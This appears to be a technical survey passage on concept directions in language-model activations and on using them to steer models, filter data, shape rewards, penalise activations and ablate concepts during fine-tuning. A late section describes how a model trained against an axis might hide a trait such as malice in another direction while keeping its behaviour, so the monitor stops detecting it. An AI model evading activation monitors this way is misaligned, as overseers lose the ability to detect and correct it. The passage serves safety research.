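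Having a separate axis for each of two concepts may still not be enough to capture a conflict between them. The same study built axes for dilemmas that set two moral concepts against each other, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would take hours. On average, only 12% of a dilemma's axis lay in the plane of its two concepts, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated moral concepts. Some of the remaining 88% probably reflects the dilemmas' narrative style.

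Two checks can help spot a poor fit with little compute. Braun studied steering in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of example pairs about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Each pair gives a difference vector. Steering was more reliable when these vectors pointed in a similar direction to their average, and when the axis separated the positive and negative activations well. Braun explains the failures by arguing that a straight line is sometimes a bad approximation of the behaviour.

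The first measure needs a baseline, because each pair contributes to the average it is compared with. If k difference vectors of equal length are all at right angles to each other, each still has a cosine of 1/√k with their average, which is 0.18 for 32 pairs. Using pairs that didn't contribute to the axis avoids this problem.

Several methods do more than a single subtraction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) starts with the difference between a concept's average and the mean of many concepts' averages. It then projects this difference onto a subspace chosen to keep the variation within the target concept and suppress the variation it shares with the others. Freenor and Alvarez used rotations because many encoders produce vectors of equal length, which lie on the surface of a sphere. The rotations hardly changed the results. On one set of English sentences,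 they scored 0.84, while a mean-difference method adapted to the sphere scored 0.83.

Extra dimensions also require more data. When Reblitz-Richardson applied principal component analysis to the differences within 32 pairs, the first component explained only 8% to 11% of the variance and barely resembled the classifier axis. Further components would presumably be even noisier.

### New text and changing weights

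An axis can rank new texts correctly even when its old cutoff no longer classifies them well. Reblitz-Richardson built the moral axes from short statements and tested them on the narrative dilemmas. In more than 90% of pairs on average, the moral text scored higher than its neutral partner. But with the cutoffs learned from the short statements, the classifiers for authority and loyalty did little better than chance, because the new kind of writing shifted all the scores. Someone who filters training data with an axis should therefore set the cutoff using a labelled sample of those data.

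The direction itself also depends on the examples. In the 7B version of the model, the study compared its axes with ones built from 30 vignettes that other researchers had written and validated. The cosines between the two axes for the same moral concept ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. These are well above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in that space, but very low for axes meant to represent the same concept. Five vignettes per concept give noisy averages, so axes built from better samples might agree more. But these axes used a shared neutral baseline, which may have inflated their agreement.

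A low cosine between two axes for the same concept doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Two axes may both capture the concept but contain different irrelevant features.

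Training adds another difficulty because it changes the model that the axis came from, starting with the first update. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the moral axes at 37 points early in the original training of OLMo-2 1B. Their mean cosine was 0.06 at the start, peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. During the decline, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. The geometry kept changing after accuracy levelled off, so high accuracy for a newly trained axis is no evidence that an older axis still applies. The drift may be smaller during fine-tuning, which usually changes a model much less than its original training does.

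*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found another kind of mismatch, between a steered behaviour and the edit that produced it. The researchers built a steering direction permanently into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. In some runs the steered behaviour reverted substantially, but fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edit's change along the direction, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning disturbed this direction 2.9 times as much as random ones, but mostly not in a way that would reverse the edit.

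The edit remained in the weights while the behaviour it was supposed to produce faded. Scores on an axis used to monitor training could likewise stay stable while the model's behaviour changes, although the experiment didn't test this. A sensible precaution is to extract the axis again at several points during fine-tuning, compute its cosine similarity with the original, and have a judge rate the model's answers at the same points.

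### Whether moving along the axis changes behaviour

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well various methods detect a concept and how well they steer a model towards it. It tested them on two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each of the four combinations of model and layer had 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples per concept.

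The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning the concept but ignores the instruction scores badly. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

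| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means had the highest detection score, in a statistical tie with the linear classifier and ReFT-r1. At steering, prompting beat every method that works on activations, and the difference in means scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The linear classifier scored less than half as high as the difference in means at steering, despite matching it at detection. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that steering along an axis will change the model's behaviour.

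The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The texts without the concept were the same for every concept, a design that produced spurious similarity in the moral study. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while most of those without it came from the Gemma models, so an axis could partly detect which model wrote the text. Wu and colleagues included harder test cases, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. They also acknowledge that their list leans towards concepts tied to particular words, so the results may not carry over to concepts like malice or flattery.

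Later work has improved steering considerably, mostly by training the direction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains it so that adding it makes answers with the concept more likely and removing it makes ordinary answers more likely. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used the same scoring to compare ways of steering answers towards different levels of thinking. For answers that show understanding, its optimised method scored 0.950 and mean-difference steering scored 0.752. The tasks differ from the original ones, so the 0.752 isn't comparable with mean-difference steering's original score, which was about a third as high.

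Prompting remains a strong baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the larger Gemma 2 model and got 1.079, almost the same as the original result for that model. The ranking of the other methods is less settled. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, did worse than the difference in means in the original comparison, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

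Some directions predict an outcome without giving control over it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model's answers correct more often. Directions chosen in seven ways all changed the outputs, but none consistently improved them. A direction trained with reinforcement learning raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but without the comparison to a random direction, it would have been easy to mistake a change in the outputs for an improvement.

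A failed steering attempt doesn't always discredit the axis, though. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a classifier's direction at a single layer had no effect on behaviour because later layers cancelled the change. When the researchers added it across a range of layers, the change persisted to the output.

### Checks before using an axis in training

The easiest check is to rebuild the axis from matched pairs. For flattery, each pair would be two replies to the same question, with the same facts, verdict and length, only one of which flatters. Each concept needs its own neutral texts. If two supposedly unrelated axes still have a high cosine similarity, their pairs probably share something unintended. The axis should also be compared with a classifier that only counts words, because an axis that does no better may be detecting vocabulary.

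The axis should also outperform a random direction of equal length, added at the same layers and with the same strength. Any large enough push changes a model's output, often by damaging it. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the axis, so it gives an equal push with almost none of the concept. Several random directions are better than one, since a single one might be unusually harmful or harmless. Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding or removing the moral axes changed the model's text as expected, but treats this as preliminary because the test lacked this control, which fine-tuning experiments also need.

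The effect should also be specific. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) accepts a set of test prompts only if steering a behaviour changes that behaviour, and changes it at least 1.5 times as much as any other. For example, if steering along a flattery axis raises the flattery rating by 30 points, it must not shift the ratings for humour or honesty by more than 20. The ratio is a judgement call, but a researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

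Fabien, writing on the Alignment Forum while at the organisation SaferAI, describes a stricter test called activation patching. It takes two sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", with activations h_A and h_B. Then it replaces only the second sentence's component along the unit axis d:

h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · d) d

If the axis contains everything the model uses about gender, the model should now continue the second sentence as it would the first. But an axis that also carried other information could pass this test, so Fabien repeated it on politics and simple facts, where a gender axis should have little effect.

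The last check is whether the direction works on unfamiliar text. In Fabien's experiments on the model GPT-J, ordinary classifiers failed to find a direction that the model used for gender. A direction optimised for the patching test did much better, and it also worked on harder sentences and in French. But it worked much less well in a later experiment on ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped, where the difference in means still did reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. So the unfamiliar text should include samples of the data the developer plans to train on, and the test should measure the behaviour the developer wants to change.

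## Selecting data, giving rewards and adding loss terms with an axis

The simplest way to use an axis in training is as a score. A developer can score every training example before training and drop the most flattering ones. During reinforcement learning, the developer can score the answers a model generates and reward the least flattering. The developer can also add the score to the loss, so that each update also pushes the score down.

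A filter or a reward needs only a number for each text, so an axis from a separate sentence encoder is enough. A loss term also needs a gradient with respect to the weights of the model in training, which the encoder can't supply directly. The encoder's score for a training example doesn't depend on those weights. Its score for a generated answer does, but the gradient can't be calculated through the step that picks each token. A small change to the weights might raise the probability of "brilliant" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the text either contains the word or doesn't, so most tiny changes don't alter the text or its score.

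For a fixed text, a model's own activations change smoothly as its weights change, so the loss can include a term that uses an axis in activation space.

### Filtering training data

To filter out flattery, a developer would embed the assistant's answer from each example, project it onto the flattery axis and drop the examples above a cutoff. If the developer embedded the whole conversation instead, an assistant's refusal to help with a cruel prank could score high on a malice axis because of the user's request.

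Filtering wastes data when the unwanted trait is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are flattering, and the filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It removes 90 flattering examples and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the removed examples are harmless, and ten flattering examples remain. Giving flagged examples less weight in the loss, or having someone rewrite them, would waste less data.

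A brief literature search found no study comparing a language model trained on data filtered with an axis to one trained on the unfiltered data, though it could easily have missed one. A good experiment would also include a third model trained on data with the same number of examples removed at random, since a smaller dataset can itself change a model's behaviour. How training data shapes trait directions is also poorly understood. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that these directions form early in pretraining and persist, but does not establish which features of the data shape them.

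Even with a better axis, filtering can't separate two traits that appear in every example, like the Spanish and the capital letters in Tan and colleagues' maths answers. It would probably also miss the number sequences that passed a teacher model's trait to a student, because the encoder would have only numbers to embed.

A filter could instead compare each training answer with what the model would have written anyway. If an answer scores 0.50 for flattery and the model's own answer scores 0.45, training on it probably teaches little flattery. If the model's own answer scores 0.10, training is more likely to teach it. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, compute a similar difference in activations and use it to steer the model during training. Before training, they generate one answer to each prompt, average its activations at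 a middle layer, and subtract this average from the reference answer's average. Projecting the result onto a flattery axis would give a relative flattery score. This requires generating an answer for every example, so it takes much more compute than running an encoder.

### Rewarding sampled answers

Schramowski and colleagues used their moral axis to filter GPT-2's next tokens without changing the model's weights. The same kind of score could also serve as a reward in training, which would change the weights. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that an external evaluator's reward may not be differentiable, meaning it has no usable gradient. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the gradient of the answer's probability instead.

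If π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) is the reward, the expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible answers. Its gradient is

Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

because ∇π = π ∇log π. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. The reward only multiplies the gradient of the log probability, so an encoder can compute it from the finished text.

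Chen and colleagues describe a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the others:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

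Suppose four answers have flattery projections of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the projection with its sign reversed. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training reinforces the least flattering answer most.

Projections of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give almost exactly the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. If the answers are about equally flattering, their scores may differ because of length or subject, and the model would train on this noise as strongly as on a real difference. The developer could skip the division or ignore groups whose scores are too close together.

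The developer also needs to combine the axis score with a reward for doing the task, because a model could avoid flattery by giving an empty answer. One such reward is r = r_task − γp, where p is the projection onto the flattery axis and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The same brief search found no study that used a plain projection as the reward for a language model. The closest result is from Chen and colleagues, who worked on problems with automatically checkable answers. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues adjusted the advantages of wrong answers using a direction that contrasts correct and incorrect answers. They report that this recovered a useful training signal, which carried over to maths benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. This is decent evidence that a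 direction can help assign credit in reinforcement learning, but correctness is easier to check than flattery, and the automatic checker still supplied the main reward.

### Penalising the projection

With an axis in the model's own activations, a developer can penalise the trait directly. If h is an activation, v̂ is the unit axis and p = h · v̂ is the projection, the new loss is

L_total = L + λp²

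where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of λp² with respect to p is 2λp, and the gradient of p with respect to h is v̂, so the penalty adds 2λp v̂ to the gradient. This points along the axis and grows with the projection.

The sentence with a projection of 0.575 from the earlier worked example shows the effect. Suppose training could move the vector itself, with a step size η, and the penalty were the only loss. One step would give

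p ← p − 2ηλp = (1 − 2ηλ)p

With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the projection by 0.8, so it falls from 0.575 to 0.460, then to 0.368, then to 0.294. The component perpendicular to the axis does not change.

Training examples may push against the penalty. If the ordinary loss pushes the projection up with a constant strength g, the penalty balances it when 2λp = g, or p = g/(2λ). Doubling λ halves the remaining projection, but no finite λ brings it to zero, whereas ablation removes the component completely.

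Training also changes activations only indirectly, by updating the weights, and this creates several problems. A penalty at layer 20 sends no gradient to the layers after it, so they could rebuild the trait from other information. Training can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations. If h halves in length, the penalty falls by three quarters, although the angle between h and the axis hasn't changed. A penalty on the cosine of that angle avoids this but ignores length.

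Zero may also be the wrong target. In the worked example, the average plain sentence had a projection of 0.230, so pushing every projection to zero would make the vectors less flattering than plain text. The penalty λ(p − 0.230)² would push projections toward the plain average instead. With the same settings, the first step would reduce the projection from 0.575 to 0.506.

### Early penalties on gender bias

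Researchers first used such penalties to reduce gender bias. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, applied one to the word vectors of a small language model while training it from scratch. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

They found the gender directions much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had, from the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman". They kept enough directions to explain half the variation, then penalised the squared projections onto those directions of words that should be neutral. They recomputed the directions at every update, so in principle the model could also lower the penalty by changing the embeddings of the gendered words.

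To measure the bias, they had each trained model generate a million words. For each word, they compared how often it appeared near female words and near male words, and took the logarithm of the ratio. A score of zero means no association with either gender. One version of the measure counted the ten words on each side equally, while the other gave gradually less weight to more distant words. These are the results for a model trained on news articles:

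| Penalty strength λ | Mean absolute bias, ten words on each side | Mean absolute bias, fading weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 118.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 116.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 116.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 121.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 120.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. A penalty of 0.5 reduced bias by a third on the first measure without making predictions worse, but every penalty increased bias on the second measure. The two measures also gave conflicting results at moderate penalties on a second collection of text, while both improved on the third.

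Bordia and Bowman put more trust in a third measure, the slope that relates each word's bias in the generated text to its bias in the training text. At λ = 0.5, the slope fell from 0.22 to 0.14 with the ten-word window and from 0.29 to 0.20 with fading weights. The penalty probably weakened the link, but how much bias remained depended on the measure. They thought it highly likely that significant bias remained that they couldn't detect.

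Another 2019 paper, *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, cites Gonen and Goldberg, who showed that gender is still easy to recover after its projection is minimised. As Bordia and Bowman explain, the neutral words keep almost the same positions relative to one another. "Nurse" and "receptionist" might both project to zero but still lie close together, so a classifier can learn that their neighbourhood is stereotypically female. The gender-equalizing loss therefore penalises bias in the model's output, which adjusts the whole network instead of only the word vectors.

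*Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) extended the projection penalty to BERT and four similar models. These models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so the researchers fine-tuned the weights. The first loss term was the squared dot product between the vector of each occupation or other stereotyped word and each gendered word's average vector, such as that of "she" or "he". The second term kept the vectors in sentences with gendered words close to their original values. The first term had a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8.

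This penalty is stricter than removing a gender axis. If the vector for "nurse" is perpendicular to those for both "she" and "he", it is also perpendicular to their sum, which represents what the two pronouns have in common. The penalty could therefore remove information that has nothing to do with gender.

The experiment included a useful control, in which the researchers applied the same training to randomly chosen words. The table shows how many of three tests found significant gender bias, along with the average score on five language tasks:

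| Encoder | Biased tests: original | Biased tests: after penalty | Biased tests: random words | Task score: original | Task score: after penalty | Task score: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 3 | 1 | 3 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 2 | 0 | 2 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 2 | 1 | 2 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 0 | 2 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

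For four of the five models, only the gender penalty reduced the number of biased tests, so the choice of words clearly mattered. But RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points on the language tasks, and they lost just as much with the control, so the drop seems to come from this kind of fine-tuning in general. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to it.

BERT's results are less convincing. In a further test, the right answer was to stay neutral about whether one sentence followed from another. The share of pairs on which BERT was at least 70% confident in the neutral answer rose from 83.2% to 89.3%, but training on random words raised it to 87.0%, more than half of the improvement, without targeting gender. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) later adapted the loss to remove two dimensions at once, warmth and competence.

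A penalty can also work without a straight line. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with text classifiers that learn shortcuts, such as treating any review that mentions food as positive. It trains a small network to change the text's embedding until a separate classifier can no longer identify the concept it contains. Another network is trained to rebuild the original embedding from the changed one, which discourages the first from removing other information. These aims conflict, because a perfect reconstruction would also restore the concept. On film reviews, the method improved one model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10 points.

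That is a real change in behaviour, but a classifier's failure to detect a concept is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Kaneko and Bollegala describe an experiment by Elazar and Goldberg in which the accuracy of a classifier trained alongside the model fell to chance at recognising a personal attribute. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, recognised the attribute with substantial accuracy.

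### Training towards a direction or holding it in place

The penalty can also be reversed to strengthen a wanted trait. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, did this for honesty in Llama-2-13b-chat. He built the axis from factual statements, pairing an honest persona and a correct answer with a dishonest persona and an incorrect one. The loss for each chosen activation was

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

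which is zero when the activation points along the honesty axis and 0.5 when it points the opposite way. He applied it at layers 11 to 17, at one position just before the answer, and added a smaller next-token loss to keep the output from degenerating. He also trained a dishonest model with the direction reversed, and trained other models on the correct or incorrect answers alone.

Ackerman also tested whether training on true-or-false questions would affect open-ended answers. The models answered 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that gave them a reason to lie, such as a request to sell holidays at a resort with many complaints. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which of two answers was more honest. They saw each pair in both orders, and a judgement that changed with the order counted as a tie.

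On the lying prompts, GPT-4 preferred the honesty-tuned model 76% of the time and the original 10% of the time, while Claude preferred the honesty-tuned model 71% of the time and the original 19%. The model trained only on correct answers showed no significant improvement with either judge. Training on the axis therefore seems to have taught the model something more general than how to answer factual questions.

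This result is promising, but the samples are small. Honesty tuning scored higher than ordinary steering, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, even with all 41 prompts combined. Ackerman also trained different parts of the network in the two conditions, so the axis may not explain the whole gap. Perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed, but he noticed that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and that pushing too hard produced gibberish.

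Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use a penalty to preserve a trait the model already has. Their axis points from activations on harmless requests to activations on malicious ones, and earlier work had shown that adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse. They fine-tuned three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, recomputing the axis at several points during training. In every model the axis drifted from its original direction, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

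The researchers therefore recorded the projection of every answer token before training, z₀, and penalised any departure from it:

L_total = L + α Σ |z − z₀|

The sum covers all layers and all answer tokens. The penalty pulls the projection toward its starting value rather than toward zero. Because the penalty uses the absolute value, its pull is equally strong for small and large changes, while the pull of a squared penalty weakens as the projection approaches its target.

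Du and colleagues report that a penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2 usually reduced the drift and the safety risks without hurting performance on the new task. Weights of 1 or 2 reduced the risks further, but the model learned less of the task. Their improved version applies a strong penalty early, when the drift is fastest, and then returns to ordinary fine-tuning. It also adds about 1,000 safety-related examples, so its results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

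*RefusalGuard* (2026) protects several refusal directions instead of one. It freezes the original model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations, with a penalty for changing the part of the activation relevant to refusal. Both methods preserve a wanted trait, so their success doesn't guarantee that a penalty could stop a model from learning an unwanted one.

*Coffee* (Zeng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer match, using an image generator. The researchers consider someone who wants the model to learn their face but has only photos of themselves in sunglasses. They fine-tuned the generator's text encoder, which turns prompts into embeddings, and penalised any change in the cosine between the embeddings for "person" and "sunglasses". Because the encoder itself was being trained, the penalty's gradient reached it directly through its embeddings.

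They tested eight unwanted concepts, with ten training images for each. The generated images' average similarity to the unwanted concept was 0.047 before fine-tuning, 0.118 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.059 with the penalty. A standard measure of image quality fell from 2.35 with ordinary fine-tuning to 2.15 with the penalty. The method seems to prevent most of the unwanted learning, but both the penalty and the similarity score rely on CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. Human ratings of whether the sunglasses appeared would be a more independent test.

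### Choosing the direction in advance

The methods so far begin with a direction the model has already formed. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead pick a direction before training and encourage the model to put a concept there. They hope this will make the concept easier to remove later, because nobody will have to search for it.

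They tested the idea on colours, not language. Their model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. The input is the amount of red, green and blue in a colour. The encoder turns these into a vector ẑ of four or five numbers, scaled to length one, and the decoder turns ẑ back into a colour. The ordinary loss is the squared reconstruction error. Fraser and Wielopolski add three kinds of term:

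- **Attraction** pulls labelled examples of red towards a chosen unit vector v̂, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The loss is 1 − ẑ · v̂, which is 0 at the anchor and 2 at the opposite point.
- **Repulsion** keeps other colours away. One version penalises max(0, ẑ · v̂), so it affects every vector within 90 degrees of the anchor. Another penalises the square of the coordinate in red's dimension, so it clears the negative side too.
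- **Separation** spreads all the colours out. For every pair in a batch, it adds (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰. The high power means that only very similar directions matter. A cosine of 0.99 gives 0.37, while a cosine of 0.9 gives less than 0.0001.

Repulsion and separation apply to every example, so they need no labels. Repulsion therefore pushes red away from the dimension too, so the training schedule for the version with repulsion first emphasises repulsion to clear the dimension, then attraction to bring red back. Attraction used about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 (0.09%), and the researchers made the labels noisy to imitate imperfect supervision.

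They also describe a subspace version for concepts that don't fit on a line. It penalises coordinates outside a chosen set of dimensions but doesn't constrain the concept's layout within them. In the attraction-only model below, they used it to confine vivid colours to two dimensions, which required about 108 more labels. They report that removing red also works without this step.

After training, the researchers removed red in two ways. Suppression removes the red component from ẑ whenever the model runs. Weight ablation permanently sets the weights that write to and read from red's dimension to zero. The table shows the increase in reconstruction error from a baseline of about zero:

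| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: weight ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These errors are about as large as expected if the model had lost red completely. If suppression makes the decoder output middle grey, each of the three colour values is wrong by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. If ablation makes the decoder output a random colour, the expected mean squared error is one third.

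The damage to cyan shows why the repulsion terms matter. Cyan is the opposite of red, and with attraction alone the model could use the negative side of red's dimension for it, so deleting the dimension destroyed both colours. With repulsion, the dimension was reserved for red, and deleting it left cyan intact. It's less clear why suppression didn't damage cyan in the first model. The paper's formula would remove negative components as well as positive ones, so perhaps the researchers applied it only to colours on the red side.

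The table also shows results from some of the best models rather than typical ones. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 models for each experiment and compared them on how selectively red could be removed and on two validation losses, one for reconstruction and one for how well the concepts were organised. From the models with the best trade-offs among the three, they chose the most selective. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the intervention, with 1 being a perfect fit. Across the runs, selectivity averaged 0.95 for suppression (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.86 for weight ablation (standard deviation 0.15), so permanent removal was much less reliable.

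These results don't establish whether anchoring works in a language model. Red has an exact definition, the input has only three dimensions, and the decoder gets information only through ẑ. A concept like malice depends on context, people disagree about how to label it, and information in a language model can travel through many layers and tokens. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages and applying a weak attraction to every token in them, starting with models about the size of GPT-2. They also warn that ablation might leave traces that help someone recover the deleted concept.

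### Training against the measure

A general objection to training on an axis is that the score may stop tracking the behaviour once the model is trained to change the score. Suppose a malice axis predicts harmful answers well, and a developer adds a loss term that penalises high scores on it. The model could become less malicious, or it could represent malice in a different direction and behave as before. The loss would fall either way, so the developer could no longer rely on the axis to detect malice. In the older work, a concept could often be recovered after training had minimised a measure of it, but this doesn't show how often a language model would retain a trait such as malice undetected.

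The risk depends on how the developer uses the score. If the score is used to filter training data, the model can't affect it, so the main danger is that the filter misses some examples it should remove. If an encoder's score is used as a reward, the model can change the score only by changing its text. It might learn to flatter in ways the encoder doesn't detect, but a person reading the answers could still notice.

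A model could also satisfy a penalty on activations without changing its answers, so the developer should judge success by a measure that was not used in training, such as ratings of the answers or a classifier trained afterwards.

Sparse Concept Anchoring replies that its method gives the model no reason to hide a concept. The method only encourages the model to put red in a particular place, and doesn't penalise it for representing red. The paper also expects anchoring to help the model learn the concept, since it might separate red more cleanly from other colours.

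This reply works well for the attraction term but less well for repulsion, which early in training pushes red out of its intended dimension and could lead the model to store some of it elsewhere. Attraction doesn't prevent a second copy of red, because it acts only on the labelled examples and doesn't constrain the other dimensions. In the selected colour models, the large errors after weight ablation suggest that little of red survived outside its dimension. A language model has far more room for a second copy, and ruling one out would require testing the model's behaviour after removing the anchored direction.

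## Removing a concept's directions during fine-tuning

Ablation, unlike a penalty, removes the whole component along the axis whenever the model runs. During fine-tuning, it also changes what the weights learn, because it removes the training signal along that axis.

### The formula, forwards and backwards

For a single unit axis v̂, ablation replaces an activation h with

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

In the earlier example, a sentence with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) had a projection of 0.575 on the flattery axis (0.986, 0.164, 0). Subtracting 0.575 times the axis from the vector gives about (−0.068, 0.405, 0.1), which has a projection of zero on the axis. The third entry stays the same because the axis's third entry is zero.

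For a concept with several directions, put them into a matrix Q as columns, each of length one and at right angles to the others:

h ← h − QQᵀh

Qᵀh is the list of h's projections onto the axes, and multiplying it by Q rebuilds the part of h that lies in the subspace. This works only if the axes are perpendicular. For example, the axes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) are 60 degrees apart and together span the whole plane, so ablating both should leave nothing. But subtracting both projections from the vector (1, 0) gives (−0.25, −0.43). So the developer must first convert the axes to perpendicular ones that span the same subspace.

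Ablation removes the difference between flattering and plain sentences. But as with the penalty, zero isn't a neutral value, so ablation puts both kinds of sentence slightly outside the usual range.

Training finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss through each operation. Write the ablation as h′ = Ph, with P = I − QQᵀ. By the chain rule, and because P is symmetric,

∂L/∂h = P · ∂L/∂h′

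The backward pass also removes the gradient's component along the flattery axis. If the gradient arriving from the later layers is (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), the earlier layers receive about (0.041, −0.243, 0.4), which is at a right angle to the axis. This is because the ablation cancels any movement of h along the axis, so that movement can't change the loss.

Suppose the training examples give reckless advice in French. Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce the loss by making the model's activations more reckless in general. If the developer ablates the reckless direction during training, that change no longer reduces the loss, so the model has to learn other things, such as French or the specific advice in the examples. When the developer stops ablating the direction, the model can represent recklessness again, but training should not have strengthened it.

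Ablating a direction during fine-tuning can fail in two ways. First, as with a penalty, layers after the ablated one can rebuild the direction. Second, weight changes made for other reasons can shift the component along that direction, and the gradient won't correct the shift because the ablated component doesn't affect the loss.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-implements the original method. In the original, the developer fine-tunes the model normally and compares its activations before and after. The difference contains everything the model learned, so the developer splits it into directions, using either principal components or sparse-autoencoder features. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each direction most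 strongly and selects the directions whose texts show the unwanted concept. The developer fine-tunes the original model again with the selected directions ablated, and stops ablating them when training ends.

Riché and colleagues needed the method for data that show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports translated into French. Their version works as follows:

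1. Train a low-rank adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Generate answers to 512 prompts with this adapter attached.
3. Run the model over the same answers with and without the adapter, and record the activations of each answer token at three layers.
4. Compute the principal components of the differences and keep the top five at each layer.
5. For both ends of each component, collect the 20 passages that activate it most. A language model describes what they have in common, then rates from 0 to 100 how relevant this is to the unwanted concept.
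6. Ablate every component that scores at least 70 at either end while fine-tuning on the real task.
7. Lift the ablation.

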